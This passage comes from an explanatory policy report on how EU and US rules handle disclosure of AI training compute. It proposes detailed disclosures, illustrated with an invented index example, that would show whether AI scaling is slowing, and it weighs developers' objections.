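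The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, includes a standard documentation form. Developers enter the training compute in FLOP, how they estimated it, and the training time, and the authorities can ask to see the form. The code encourages developers to consider publishing this information but doesn't require it. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which doesn't include the form.

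American law requires less disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. No developer has to disclose compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and has similar requirements.

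A proposed federal rule would have come closer to tracking the growth of training runs. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on any training run above 1e26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

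| Rule | Compute figure reported | Who receives it | What the public learns about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 1e25 FLOP | FLOP to two significant figures | European Commission | That the model is on the systemic-risk list |
| EU technical documentation | FLOP and training time | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Code of Practice form | FLOP, method and training time | The same authorities, on request | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
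| California's SB 53 | None | – | At most, that a model exceeded 1e26 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | – | At most, that a model exceeded 1e26 |
| Proposed US federal rule, abandoned | Notice of runs above 1e26 | Commerce Department | Nothing |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the newest models, the AI Office can therefore already obtain the compute figures that outsiders lack, but it must keep trade secrets confidential.

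### Why crossing a threshold does not reveal growth

Suppose a developer announces one model a year for three years and confirms only that each exceeded 1e26 FLOP. The announcements would be the same whether training compute had barely grown (1.1e26, 1.2e26 and 1.3e26) or had grown tenfold each year (1.1e26, 1.1e27 and 1.1e28). A threshold also becomes less informative over time, because once every leading model exceeds it, another crossing reveals nothing about the largest runs. GPT-4 had already passed the EU's threshold in 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

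The number of models above a compute threshold would keep rising through a severe input slowdown, so counting them doesn't solve the problem. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If developers instead finished the clusters under construction and then stopped increasing their investment in the largest runs, Epoch projected that the count would still reach 61 by 2030. Each new model above the threshold adds to the total even if it is no larger than the last.

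Missing data makes such counts even less reliable. Of 70 notable base models from 2023 in Epoch AI's data, only 44 had known or estimated training compute. If companies disclosed more, the number of models known to exceed a compute threshold could rise without any developer training a larger model.

### The smallest useful disclosure

Developers would answer most of the questions about a slowdown if they published seven items for each new flagship model and for any other model that took more compute than their previous largest model.

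Developers would first have to disclose training compute in FLOP, with separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and other post-training, and the number format used for each. Suppose a developer's last model took 1e26 FLOP, nearly all of it for pre-training, and its new one takes 1.1e27 but is only slightly better. If 1e27 of that went to pre-training, the small gain would be evidence against larger pre-training runs. If 1e27 went to reinforcement learning, the developer didn't try a larger pre-training run, so the small gain wouldn't be evidence either way about such runs. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for post-training compute, since developers have published little about how reinforcement learning scales.

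Developers should also disclose when each stage of training began and ended. Release dates are a poor substitute because some companies hold models back for months. If one model used three times as much compute as another and their training runs ended 20 months apart, compute grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. An analyst who knew only that the releases were 14 months apart would calculate a factor of 2.6. The training dates also show which year's chips and budget each run used, and how much time researchers had to improve their methods between runs.

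For data, the developer would report how many unique tokens the model was trained on and how many times each was used on average, separately for human-written and synthetic text. If a model performed worse than expected, these figures would show whether the developer had run out of new text. A single total would not, because it counts repeated text the same as new text.

If other models produced some of the training data, the developer would report both the compute used to generate the data and the compute used to train those models. Readers could then decide which of these to count toward the new model's total. Without these figures, a small model that learned from a very large one seems to have required far less compute than it did.

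Developers would next have to disclose their total R&D compute, divided into final runs, experiments and inference by AI systems doing research. This breakdown would show whether algorithmic progress had slowed because researchers had less compute for experiments. If progress slowed despite plenty of compute, there would still be several possible explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies also publish their total R&D spending and their own price index, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

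A developer would provide the most direct evidence about returns by comparing a model's actual loss with the loss forecast from smaller models trained with the same recipe. To prove that it hadn't changed the forecast afterwards, the developer could deposit a copy with an auditor before the run. It could publish the comparison without revealing the compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If it also trained smaller models with the previous recipe, the results would show whether new methods save more compute at larger scale, which Cunningham and colleagues also want to know.

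Finally, developers would list large runs that they abandoned or never released, with the compute used and the reason for stopping. If a company made four large runs and released only the two that met its forecasts, the public would see two successes and conclude that returns were steady. The list would also show whether developers had stopped attempting larger runs or had tried them and failed. Regulators may already have a claim to some of this information. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the AI Act.

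### How the items would settle a slowdown

The invented index from earlier normally gains 14.4 points a year, because training compute contributes 0.7 OOM, algorithms contribute 0.5, and each OOM is worth 12 points. This year it gains only 10.8 points. The developer discloses only a compute total, calculated by the EU's rules, which rose fivefold from 2e26 to 1e27 FLOP. An analyst divides 10.8 by the usual 1.2 OOM, gets 9 points per OOM, and reports that returns have fallen by a quarter.

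At least four explanations fit these facts.

| Explanation | Growth of the training run itself | Growth of R&D compute | Supply of new text | Loss at the run's actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns fell | 5 times | Normal | Enough | Worse than forecast |
| New text ran short | 5 times | Normal | Too little | Worse than forecast |
| Half the compute generated data | 2.5 times | Normal | Enough | As forecast |
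| Researchers had less compute for experiments | 5 times | Slower | Enough | As forecast |

Suppose the developer then publishes the model's loss, which is 1.851. The earlier curve has a floor of 1.800, and each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining error. The last model's loss was 1.860, so the forecast for a fivefold larger run is 1.845. The new model seems to have made only 60% of the expected gain, which looks like further evidence of falling returns.

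The breakdown by stage reverses that conclusion. If the developer used 5e26 FLOP, half of its total, to generate synthetic data, the training run took only the other 5e26, which is 2.5 times the previous run. The model achieved 1.851, exactly what the curve predicts for a run of that size. The gain in the index also matches the expected 10.8 points, based on 0.4 OOM from compute and 0.5 OOM from algorithms, so returns to training compute did not fall.

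Different items would be decisive in the other three cases. If the run did grow fivefold but its loss was higher than forecast, the token counts would help to distinguish a shortage of text from a fall in returns. If the loss matched the forecast, slower growth in R&D compute would suggest that researchers had too little compute for experiments. The single total that the law already requires would therefore be the least useful part of the disclosure.

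### Objections to disclosure

Developers regard their compute as a competitive advantage. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately keep it secret because of the scale of their investment. But readers could diagnose a slowdown without exact figures. If developers reported compute in bands a quarter of an OOM wide (a factor of about 1.8), readers could always distinguish normal growth of 0.7 OOM a year from half that rate over two years. Over a single year, they sometimes couldn't. Bands a whole OOM wide would be too wide even over two years.

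A rival could still learn from these figures which stage of training deserves more money. That is a serious objection to immediate disclosure, but a one-year delay would weaken it. If better methods cut the necessary compute to a third or a tenth each year, an old figure is a poor guide to what a rival should spend now, though it is just as useful for comparing two past models. The delay would, however, make forecasters wait. The public would have learned GPT-4.5's training compute in February 2026, a year after its release and more than a year after the argument about the wall.

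Information about where and when a large run is taking place might help someone attack the data centre or steal the model, but developers wouldn't have to disclose locations, and they could give dates only after the run had finished. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 developers already described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. It is harder to answer the concern that a hostile government would learn from precise figures how much compute it needs for a dangerous capability. Confidential reporting would be safer for models with such capabilities.

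The AI Office could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the average growth across companies. This would show whether inputs had slowed across the industry, provided enough companies took part. With only three companies, each could use its own figure to work out the average for the other two. An average also wouldn't show whether a particular model improved as much as its compute predicted. The AI Office could instead calculate the return for each model and publish only the result, such as "within 10% of forecast".

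Any reporting rule also gives companies a reason to choose convenient definitions. Under the EU guidelines, compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is public, so a developer could lower its reported total by publishing it. A developer could also put most of its compute into a large private model and release a smaller one that learned from it. Companies may benefit from underreporting if they want to stay below a threshold, or from exaggerating if they want to impress investors.

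Reporting total R&D compute would make it harder to understate one category, because compute that a company leaves out of that category has to appear in another. An outside auditor could check that the categories add up to the total and compare the total with the chip-hours on the cloud provider's bills. The auditor would publish an opinion on the figures without revealing the records, as financial auditors do. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders access to sensitive evidence, although the public saw little of it. Auditors would still need agreed rules for counting compute. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* points to the need for standard methods and the difficulty of verifying training runs, including runs that developers never declared.

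### What disclosure cannot fix

Even with complete records, comparisons between companies would suffer from selection bias, because companies decide how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. The records also wouldn't improve the measurement of capability. If models already score near the maximum on a test, knowing the exact training compute doesn't show how much better a model has become.

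Even a clear miss from a model's forecast might be due to a software fault or a badly chosen setting. Another run of the same size could show whether the problem persists, but few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to find out. A run that matched its forecast would be good evidence about returns up to that size, but weaker evidence about a run ten times larger.

Developers also don't know everything that outsiders want to know. OpenAI can state how much compute GPT-4.5 took and what loss it forecast. But it may not know why the model was weak at coding unless it trained comparable models with more code or different post-training.
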